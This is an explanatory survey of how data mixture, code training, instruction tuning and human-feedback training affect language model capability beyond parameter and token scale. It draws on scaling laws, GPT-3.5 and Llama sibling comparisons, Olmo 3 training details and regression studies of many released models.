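# What makes instruction-tuned language models more capable besides scale: data mixture, code, instruction tuning and human feedback

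## How an instruction-tuned model is made, and what "beyond scale" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. A chat assistant begins as such a predictor, and further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which carries out requests in plain language. Two instruction-tuned models of the same size can still differ widely in mathematics, programming or general knowledge because their developers chose different training text, included more or less program code, and applied different kinds of further training. It is hard to tell how much each choice contributes, partly because developers usually change several at once.

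### The training stages

Few developers release their full training data. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does so for its Olmo models, which makes them a useful running example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation, over 90% of it for the Olmo 3 base models. The model predicts each next token in a very large corpus, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining data came to 5.9 trillion tokens. Its data mixture, meaning the share of tokens from each source, was 76% web pages, nearly 14% academic documents, 7% code and 2.6% mathematical web pages, with scientific papers and Wikipedia supplying the rest. Pretraining produces a base model, which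 can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Mid-training keeps the same training signal as pretraining but uses a smaller, better data mixture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as the typical amount. Olmo 3 used 100 billion, of which about a fifth was synthetic mathematics, a fifth code, 14% question-and-answer material, 8% worked reasoning and 6% instructions with answers. Because instruction data now enters before instruction tuning officially begins, a recent "base model" does not reliably show what a model is like without instruction data.

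Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. The model again learns by predicting the next token, this time to reproduce the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million such examples. Other language models wrote most of the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on judgements of answers instead of example answers. In the standard version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several answers from the fine-tuned model, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Many developers now use a cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of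 better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 pairs, none ranked by a person. The preferred answer in each pair came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. For reasoning and agent work, developers often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models. Ettinger and colleagues kept it because it improved reasoning scores after further SFT had stopped helping.

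In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program scores each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that pass. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and for code it runs test cases. Olmo 3's RLVR stage used about 105,000 prompts. Roughly a fifth of them were general chat, where another language model scored the answer, so not all of the rewards were strictly verifiable.

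### Scale and the loss law

Scale here means the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C that follows from the two. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual approximation. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4N. Over the whole run this gives

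C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models, and each count was within 10% of the shortcut's estimate.

The formula leaves out the computing a model uses during reinforcement learning to generate the attempts it learns from. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, this took about five times as much computing as the updates did. The formula also leaves out the computing that went into other models whose answers serve as training data.

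Hoffmann and colleagues also supplied the standard loss law. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each actual next token. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having finitely many parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite training. For the model above, the terms come to 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.15, or about 2.02. Doubling the parameters lowers that to 1.98, and doubling the tokens instead lowers it to 1.99. Either step doubles the compute. (Two trillion tokens is more than any of the fitted runs used, so these figures are an extrapolation.)

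All of those runs used the same recipe and the same data mixture, 4% of which was code. The law therefore has no variable for what the tokens contain or for anything that happens after pretraining. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a trillion tokens that are all the word "the", which would be useless. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web corpus and on code alone, with similar results, but that check concerned how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, not how capable the resulting models were.

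Later work has tried to account for differences in data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes an explicit term for data quality. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that details of data and architecture change the coefficients of such laws, here A and B, but not the exponents. This is still a conjecture, but if it holds, better data would lower the loss at a given scale without making the scaling curve steeper.

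Two models that predict general text equally well can still differ on test questions if they learned from different corpora. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using over 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). It varied one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining corpus shifted the relation between the two losses substantially, while changing model size, context length or optimizer settings had little or no effect. The models trained for the study were small, at around 420 million parameters, and loss on the correct answer is only a proxy for accuracy.

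"Beyond scale" refers to whatever differences remain between models when N and D are equal. By the end of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had been trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, fewer than the 6.5 trillion for OLMo 2, its predecessor of the same size. Yet Olmo 3 scored 48.4 against 33.2 on a group of mathematics tests and 29.8 against 16.0 on code, though it was slightly behind on general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues credit the larger share of scientific and technical text for most of this, which is plausible, but they had also changed the attention mechanism and lengthened the context window.

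### The benchmarks

Six tests recur throughout this literature:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GSM8K: school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, considerably harder than GSM8K.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming tasks, which a program marks by running tests; results often appear as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
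- HellaSwag: choosing the most plausible continuation of a short everyday passage.
- IFEval: requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

Several of these benchmarks no longer distinguish strong models from one another. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2 on MATH and 93.8 on IFEval. The benchmarks are still informative for base models and for models small enough for researchers to train repeatedly.

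Scores also depend on how the test is run. In zero-shot testing, the model sees only the question. In few-shot testing, it first sees several solved examples, which show what form of answer the tester expects. A base model usually needs that help more than an instruction-tuned one, so a zero-shot comparison can make it look as if instruction tuning added knowledge that the base model already had but failed to present in the right format. The allowed answer length also affects scores. On MATH, the Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion parameters scores 43.8, and after SFT it scores 95.6. But the second score comes from a different test suite, in which the model could use up to 32,768 tokens, including its written reasoning. Some of the 52-point gain comes from the training and some from the extra tokens, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

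How much a model can improve after pretraining also varies by test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best further-trained models at similar pretraining compute. The base models scored almost as well on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, but far worse on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval. A study that tests only knowledge will therefore tend to find that post-training does little.

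### Giving credit for a gain

Attributing a gain to a training choice means comparing the model with the one that would have existed without that choice. Usually nobody has trained that second model, and people can disagree about what it should look like. Suppose a developer adds 100 billion tokens of code. If the total number of tokens is held fixed, the code replaces 100 billion tokens of web text, and the comparison measures code against web text. If the web text stays and the total grows, the comparison measures the combined effect of code and extra training. The number of parameters can also be held fixed or allowed to vary, and with compute fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Some researchers also express the gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match it.

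The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured size of an effect. To screen data for mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues ran short trials on 10 billion tokens, typically half from the candidate dataset and half from the web. They found that one set of synthetic quiz questions raised the MMLU score by 3 points compared with an equally long trial on web text alone. For one mathematics dataset they reported a gain of 38.2 points on GSM8K, but they compared it with the model before the trial, so the figure includes any gain that 10 billion more tokens of any kind would have produced. The same caution applies to the full mid-training stage, after which the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The stage added less than 2% to the token count, so scale can hardly explain the jump. But mid-training also lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of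 each adjustment to the parameters, and this affects scores whatever the data.

When two changes interact, even perfect comparisons cannot establish how much each one contributed. For example, a model might score 40 on a test, 50 with change A alone, 45 with change B alone, and 65 with both. If A is added first, A is worth 10 points and B 15. If B is added first, B is worth 5 and A 20. The separate gains add up to 15 points, but the two changes together gain 25, and the extra 10 come from the combination. Averaging over the two orders gives A 15 points and B 10, but this is a convention for dividing the credit, and no experiment could show that it is the right one.

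Post-training has at least one real example of this. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 Think more when it followed preference training than when it came directly after SFT. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.9 on IFEval after SFT, 80.6 after preference training, and 89.0 after reinforcement learning. Subtracting each score from the next gives a loss of 3.3 points for preference training and a gain of 8.4 for reinforcement learning. But preference training may have contributed to that gain, even though it appears to have done harm, and testing this would require a run without it.

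Such runs are expensive, so much of the evidence comes from less controlled designs. The least controlled are comparisons of released sibling models, which share a base or a family but often differ in more than the step of interest. Statistical studies of many released models can adjust for size and token count, but not for choices that developers never disclosed. Benchmark audits add some control, for instance by giving every model the same training on a task before testing it. Ablations offer the most control, because researchers train models that differ in only one ingredient. As Liu and colleagues point out, ablations are expensive, so most use small models, and their results may not carry over to large ones. Fitted formulas for data mixtures and conversions into equivalent compute rely on these kinds of results, so they share the weaknesses of the underlying runs.

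## Comparing released sibling models

The least expensive way to study a training choice is to run the same tests on two released models that differ in it. Researchers first did this at length with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. OpenAI released GPT-3 as a base model in 2020 and had released several models derived from it by the end of 2022, some with extra training on code, some with instruction tuning, and some with RLHF. One of them, ChatGPT, was much more capable than most researchers had expected, and they wanted to know which training step was responsible.

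### The GPT-3 family

OpenAI published only a short index of its models, which it later took down. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, preserved most of its contents:

| Model | Starting point | What the step added |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | Pretraining on general text, with 175 billion parameters; this is the original GPT-3 |
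| text-davinci-001 | davinci | SFT on answers written by people and on model answers that raters gave the top score |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3, details undisclosed | Training on text and billions of lines of public source code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same kind of SFT as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | Described as an improvement on text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
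| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimization for chat, at a tenth of the price; method undisclosed |

In principle, comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 should show the effect of SFT, and comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 should show that of RLHF. The effect of code is harder to isolate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how code-davinci-002 was derived from GPT-3.

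### The code hypothesis

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) gave the best-known account of the family in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay released on December 11, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. They attributed GPT-3's fluency and knowledge to pretraining. They proposed that complex reasoning likely came from training on code, and that instruction tuning and RLHF mostly unlocked abilities the base model already had. They judged complex reasoning mainly by chain-of-thought ability, meaning that a model does better on hard problems when it writes out intermediate steps.

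The case for code rested on which models could reason in steps. Code-davinci-002 and its descendants could, as could Google's PaLM, whose pretraining data was about 5% code. The original davinci, which had no code training, could not. The first version of the essay said that text-davinci-001 could not either, even though it had been through instruction tuning. After a correction from Denny Zhou of Google Brain, the essay says that it could, but much less well. A code model with only 12 billion parameters, code-cushman-001, sometimes beat the much larger text-davinci-001.

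Fu and colleagues inferred from the amounts of data and compute that there was enough code to inject a new ability, but too little instruction tuning to do more than unlock existing ones. OpenAI had reported only 77,000 instruction examples, and the instruction tuning of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM, took 0.4% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI's first code model was trained on 159 gigabytes of code, about 28% of the size of GPT-3's whole training set. The inference is weak because the amount of data does not determine how much a model learns from it. Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose sharply after mid-training, which is also small compared with pretraining, though some of that rise may also come from unlocking existing abilities.

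The essay called the role of code a hypothesis and unlocking a strong hypothesis, and said there was "no hard evidence" that code training caused chain-of-thought reasoning. Some later work dropped the caveat. For example, *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models* (2024) cites the essay among studies that have "empirically" shown that code in pretraining improves reasoning. Yao Fu's wording remained cautious in the doctoral thesis *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), where a footnote says only that "we tend to view" these abilities as already present in the base model.

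The essay also gives reasons to doubt its comparison. It suggests that code-davinci-002 probably did not start from the original GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021 instead of 2019, and it could process at least twice as much text at once, a capacity that is hard to add to a trained model with GPT-3's design. It might also have been a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and so have had far more parameters. If any of this is right, code-davinci-002 differed from davinci in several ways besides its code training, possibly including scale.

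OpenAI described code-davinci-002 as a base model, but Fu and colleagues thought it had very likely received some instruction tuning. If so, comparing it with text-davinci-002 would measure only the effect of further instruction tuning and understate the full effect.

As a cleaner test, they suggested comparing code-cushman-001 with two Google models, T5 and its instruction-tuned version Flan-T5. All three have 11 or 12 billion parameters. But T5 has a different architecture from the GPT models, with a separate network for reading the input, so comparing it with code-cushman-001 would not isolate the effect of code either.

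### Testing the GPT-3.5 models

Ye and colleagues ran all six models in the table on nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets. Performance did not rise steadily from older models to newer ones. When the prompt contained no examples, code-davinci-002 did best on reading comprehension and two kinds of sentiment analysis. Under the same condition, text-davinci-003 did best on three other tasks, including identifying parts of speech, and gpt-3.5-turbo did best on two tasks that involve inference.

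Results from three of the datasets show how much the ranking depends on the test. In the first, the model must identify the sentiment expressed about a laptop feature. In the second (SQuAD 1.1), it must find an answer in a passage, and in the third (ACE 2005), the names of people, places and organizations in a text. The last two use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and extra material.

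| Test | Examples in prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews, accuracy | 0 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Laptop reviews, accuracy | 3 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 0 | 83.6 | 78.6 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 3 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 80.7 |
| ACE 2005, F1 | 0 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 32.7 |
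| ACE 2005, F1 | 3 | 67.5 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 48.5 |

On the laptop reviews, code-davinci-002 beat the models tuned from it, both with and without examples in the prompt. This looks like what OpenAI called an alignment tax, a loss of ability from training a model to behave as people want. But Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and the complete datasets for the two newest models. At that sample size, its 6.5-point lead over text-davinci-002 when neither had examples is only about twice the standard error.

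On SQuAD, text-davinci-003 scored 17 points below code-davinci-002 without examples but came out ahead with three. Three examples are unlikely to have taught it reading comprehension. Chat-style models tend to answer in full sentences, as Ye and colleagues point out for gpt-3.5-turbo, and the scoring penalizes the extra words even when the answer is right. Most of text-davinci-003's apparent loss is probably due to answer format too.

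They also report exact match, a stricter SQuAD measure, on which code-davinci-002 leads by about nine points or more with three examples. But code-davinci-002's exact-match scores for SQuAD 1.1 are identical to its F1 scores in every column, to two decimal places. No other model's scores match this way, so this is probably a copying error.

In their essay, Fu, Peng and Khot thought that instruction tuning had made text-davinci-002 better at tasks without examples and worse at learning from examples in the prompt. The ACE 2005 results fit this account best, with text-davinci-002 beating its base, code-davinci-002, by 10 points without examples and trailing it by 32 with three. The laptop and SQuAD results don't show this trade-off, because code-davinci-002 wins in both conditions. On CoNLL 2003, another dataset of names, the pattern is reversed, and code-davinci-002 leads 69 to 55 without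 examples but trails 55 to 62 with three.

The clearest result about instruction tuning is that the original davinci stopped producing usable answers on most of the datasets Ye and colleagues checked when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts. With the word included, it did reasonably well on several of them. On those tasks, at least, the model already had the ability but needed the right prompt to show it, which is what "unlocking" means.

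### Syntax and entity tracking

Other researchers looked for effects of code on tasks unrelated to programming. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested whether models use the structure of a sentence or only the order of its words. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question, so "The dogs have eaten" becomes "Have the dogs eaten?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works here but fails on "The dogs that have eaten haven't slept", where the question should begin with "Haven't", the auxiliary of the main clause. The prompt contained up to eight examples for which both the word-order rule and the structural rule work, and the test used 100 sentences for which only the structural rule works. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, had the same design.

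Code-davinci-002 generalized better than every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model in the comparison. Among open models, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters clearly beat Llama 2 with 70 billion at forming questions, and did about as well at changing tense. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code, so this looks like good evidence that code helps with English syntax.

The Llama pair differed in more than code. Code Llama was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so Code Llama's advantage could come partly from extra training of any kind. Mueller and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned Code Llama, chosen because it did best in preliminary trials, with a Llama 2 that had no instruction tuning. They also compressed Llama 2's weights to 4 bits each to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have reduced its accuracy. But greater scale does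 not explain Code Llama's better results, because by the 6 × N × D formula it used about 40% less training compute than Llama 2 70B.

The advantage of code training also disappeared on a related test. HANS tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another when the words they share are misleading. For example, "The doctor near the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" but does not imply that the lawyer slept. On these pairs, Code Llama was right 69% of the time and Llama 2 68%. Code-davinci-002 scored 81%, and text-davinci-001, which predates the code training, scored 82%.

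Mueller and colleagues found evidence that RLHF may weaken generalization. Text-davinci-003 did at least as well as its siblings on sentences like those in the prompt, but worse than text-davinci-002 on sentences that required the structural rule. They call the finding preliminary, and the HANS scores support that caution. Text-davinci-003 was right on 70% of the misleading pairs, against 91% for text-davinci-002, but on 97% against 72% of the pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. It was more likely to say that one sentence follows from another, but its average accuracy across both kinds of pair was slightly higher.

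The evidence for code is stronger in entity tracking, the ability to follow changes to things described in a text, such as which objects are in which box after several moves. In 2024 Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal compared base models from several families with versions trained further on code, and found that the code versions did better. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, and neither did alignment tuning. This design is better than a comparison within the GPT-3 family because each code model is known to have been trained from the base model it is compared with. The mathematics result also makes it less likely that further training on any structured text would have had the same effect, although the code versions had seen more tokens than their base models.

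In *CogBench*, also from 2024, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues put 35 models through seven experiments from cognitive psychology, which measure behavior such as exploration and risk-taking. Larger models and models with RLHF tended to do better, but fine-tuning on code did not reliably help. The two results are compatible, because following variables through a program is much like following objects between boxes and less like choosing between gambles. If code helps outside programming, it may help mainly on tasks with a similar structure.

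### What the siblings do not hold constant

Sibling comparisons depend on knowing how the models differ, which outsiders often could not tell from OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's documentation warned that models made by the same method might have been trained on different data, because its models generally used the best data available at the time. Text-davinci-003 could therefore differ from text-davinci-002 in its data as well as in having RLHF. Outsiders had also assumed that text-davinci-002 was a GPT-3 model, until its new base was listed in the index. Anyone who had credited its gains over text-davinci-001 to better instruction tuning had overlooked the new base's training on code.

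The models' sizes were also uncertain. Mueller and colleagues had to rely on estimates for OpenAI's models, and Ye and colleagues suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo was smaller than text-davinci-003. If so, comparing the two cannot separate the effect of chat training from that of smaller size. The evidence is also hard to check afterwards because OpenAI withdrew its code models while Mueller and colleagues were still using them, and they had to apply for special access to finish.

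### Newer pairs of the same size

Open releases remove some of these uncertainties, since anyone can count the parameters and rerun the tests. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 70B that December. According to their model cards, both were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens with a data cutoff of December 2023, so they probably share most or all of their pretraining. Meta reports that the instruction-tuned version's scores rose from 68.0 to 77.0 on MATH, from 80.5 to 88.4 on HumanEval, and from 87.5 to 92.1 on IFEval, but stayed at 86.0 on MMLU. Better post-training probably caused the gains, and it seems to have improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following without adding general knowledge. However, Meta did not publish the post-training data, so readers cannot tell from this comparison which changes to post-training mattered, or whether some of the new data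 resembled the tests.

The Olmo models allow a more precise comparison. Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with a longer run of reinforcement learning. It scored nearly 5 points higher on IFEval. The developers disclosed both the data and the change, so the longer run probably explains the gain. That run used more computing, which the definition of scale used here does not include.

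*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measures the whole step from base to instruction-tuned model in eight pairs from four families, all released in 2024, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Both members of each pair answered the same MMLU questions, 30 per subject, with five examples in the prompt. The score stayed flat or fell by less than 2 points for Mistral 7B and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. It rose by 5 to 9 points for Gemma 2 2B and the two small Llama 3.2 models. Wang puts the noise at about 1.2 points, so the small falls may be noise, but the rises are too large to dismiss. "Instruction tuning" evidently covers different treatments with different effects on knowledge tests.

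Wang also measured how much post-training changed the models' weights. The change was under 2% of the size of the weights in the three models whose MMLU scores hardly moved, and larger in the models that gained. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between weight change and score change was 0.82. This is only suggestive, because there are so few pairs and size, family and recipe all vary together.

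The same measurements are relevant to the distinction between injecting and unlocking. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base and its instruction-tuned version score 0.9997. The base and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which was trained much further on code, score about 0.64. So code training changed the network far more than instruction tuning did, as expected from the argument about data quantities. But distance between weights is a poor measure of ability, because a small change to the right weights can alter what a model does, while a large change can leave much of its behavior intact.

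### Size alone does not order the models

Sibling comparisons are more reliable for showing that size alone does not determine which model is better. On the syntax tasks, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, even though PaLM used about three times as much training compute. With less than a fifth of the parameters, Llama 3.3 70B scores higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on MATH (77.0 to 73.8) and IFEval (92.1 to 88.6), though the larger model is ahead on MMLU (88.6 to 86.0).

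Larger models still do better when the recipe stays roughly the same. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, released together, score 51.9 on MATH with 8 billion parameters, 68.0 with 70 billion and 73.8 with 405 billion. The new recipe for Llama 3.3 added 9 points at 70 billion parameters, more than the 5.8 points gained by going from 70 billion to 405 billion in Llama 3.1.

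## Statistical studies of many released models

Two sibling models usually differ in several ways at once, so testing the pair cannot separate the effects of those differences, but testing a large collection of models sometimes can. For example, a researcher could fit a formula that predicts programming scores from parameters and training tokens alone. If models with more code in their training data tend to score higher than the formula predicts, then knowing the code share improves the prediction over using scale alone.

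This kind of regression works best when recipe and scale vary independently, and among released models they don't. Over the same years that developers have tended to use more training tokens, they have also filtered their data better and changed their architectures. A regression that includes token count but not data quality will attribute some of the benefit of better data to scale. It can also overestimate the effect of a data source or an architecture by attributing to it other improvements from the same years.

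### Predicting scores from scale and recipe

Liu and colleagues collected 92 base models, released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded design choices, such as the type of attention, and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in its pretraining data.

Many developers had not fully published the shares of different types of text in their training data. As a partial substitute, Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort them by type. For models trained on public corpora, they compared these estimates with the actual shares. The correlation was 0.92 for web pages and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books.

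They then predicted each benchmark score with a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts the models by yes-or-no questions, such as whether code makes up more than 20% of the data, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To test the predictions, they split the models into three groups and predicted each group's scores with trees fitted on the other two. They started with only the numbers of parameters and tokens, then repeatedly added the feature that reduced the error most, until no feature helped.

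The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual scores on six of the benchmarks. The first column of results shows the error from guessing the same middle score for every model. In Lambada, a model predicts the last word of a passage. MathQA has multiple-choice mathematics problems, and its score measures how far a model's probabilities for the answers are from the correct choice.

| Benchmark | Same guess for all | Scale only | Scale and recipe | Reduction from adding recipe |
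|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU, 5 examples | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| MathQA | 7.57 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

Adding recipe features to the regression reduced its error on every benchmark, but the percentages apply only to the error that remained after accounting for scale. On MMLU, scale cut the error by 8.3 points and the recipe features cut it by another 0.4. The recipe features contributed more on HumanEval, where they cut the error by 1.2 points after scale had cut it by 3.7, but more than half of the original error remained. Because scale entered the regression first, any reduction in error that either scale or the recipe could explain was attributed to scale.

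Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds, and the improvement was statistically significant on every benchmark, so a lucky split of the data is unlikely to explain it. But every repetition used the same 92 models, so the test does not show that the improvement would hold for other models. The models are also less varied than their number suggests, because 17 of them belong to EleutherAI's Pythia family and were trained on either the same corpus or a deduplicated version of it. In a regression, code share can partly stand in for membership in such a family, so an effect attributed to code may come from other things the family's models have in common.

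Apart from size, architecture mattered little. Liu and colleagues checked this in a separate analysis that corrected for the tendency of noisy results to look large. At equal scale, models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding the order of tokens, scored about 1.5 points higher than the rest. Models with grouped-query attention, which saves memory, scored 3.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.3). Both techniques are more common in recent models, so some of these small differences may come from better data.

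### Code share in the regression

Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values to find out which features drove the predictions. A feature's Shapley value for a given model is the change in the predicted score when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Each model's values sum to the difference between its predicted score and the average prediction.

A higher share of code raised the predictions for HumanEval and lowered them for four language tests: ARC Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and Lambada. Both effects appeared above roughly 20 to 25% code. Liu and colleagues concluded that 15 to 25% was a reasonable compromise between code and language performance, and that about 8% was best for language tasks alone.

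Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same result shows that code "enhances natural language reasoning at moderate proportions", with 15 to 25% as the optimum. This doesn't fit their regression, in which more code went with lower language scores and 15 to 25% was a compromise. At most, the regression is consistent with a small amount of code helping language slightly.

The losses at high code shares are also weak evidence about general-purpose models. Many of the code-heavy models in the collection, such as CodeGen and PolyCoder, were built for programming. Liu and colleagues added several 220-million-parameter models of their own, one trained only on code. Such models do badly on English prose, as expected, and their scores do not show what happens when a developer raises the code share of a general corpus from 10% to 20%.

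Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models with 460 million parameters, changing only the data mixture. Each run stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the length for which they had set the learning-rate schedule. Models this small get few answers right, so the comparison uses loss on the correct answer, where lower is better:

| Code share | Lambada | Winogrande | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
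| 10% | 3.406 | 3.944 | 2.300 | 1.533 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 3.989 | 2.293 | 1.350 |
| 25% | 3.426 | 3.966 | 2.295 | 1.331 |
| 30% | 3.426 | 3.967 | 2.295 | 1.331 |

The HumanEval results support the regression fairly well. Most of the gain came between 10% and 20% code, and there was none beyond 25%. The language results are much less clear. Lambada loss rose by 0.02 between 10% and 30% code, so the model gave the correct word about 2% less probability in relative terms. Winogrande was worst at 20%. With one reported run per mixture, differences this small could be due to chance. ARC Challenge loss jumps to 3.967 at 30% code, but this is exactly the Winogrande figure for the same mixture and may be a copying error.

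All of the runs included some code, but none used 8%. They therefore cannot confirm that 8% is best for language, or that some code is better than none. Controlled experiments with a wider range of proportions of code give better evidence on both points.

Liu and colleagues also tested an association between web text and lower scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 28.9% to 28.0% when the share of web text in the training data rose from 30% to 90%. The test has 817 questions, so the difference is about seven answers.

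### The best score at a given compute

Zhang and colleagues asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, leaving the training recipe out of their formula. They used about 5,000 existing models, mostly from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. They also tested about 2,400 more, released up to March 2026. Most were post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models. The compute figure covers only the base model's pretraining, so any gain from post-training counts as attainable with that compute.

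For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that about 98% of models score below:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here q is the attainable score, between 0 and 1, and z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so raising z by 1 means using ten times as much compute. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score approaches y₀ at very low compute and levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 1, so L is the height of the rise. The parameter β sets the steepness. Zhang and colleagues required it to be at least 0, so the curve never falls as compute grows. Changing a moves the curve left or right, and the curve is steepest at z = −a/β.

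Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary regression would. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total penalty, and a model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Because a model above counts 49 times as much as one equally far below, the best fit leaves only about 2% of models above the curve.

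Zhang and colleagues did not use the highest score at each compute level, which tends to rise with the number of models people try and can depend on a single odd model. For example, one model derived from Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best derivative of that base scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate why, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible causes.

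At 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a model with 70 billion parameters needs for 2.4 trillion tokens, the attainable scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Logic and language puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56% |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% |
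| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

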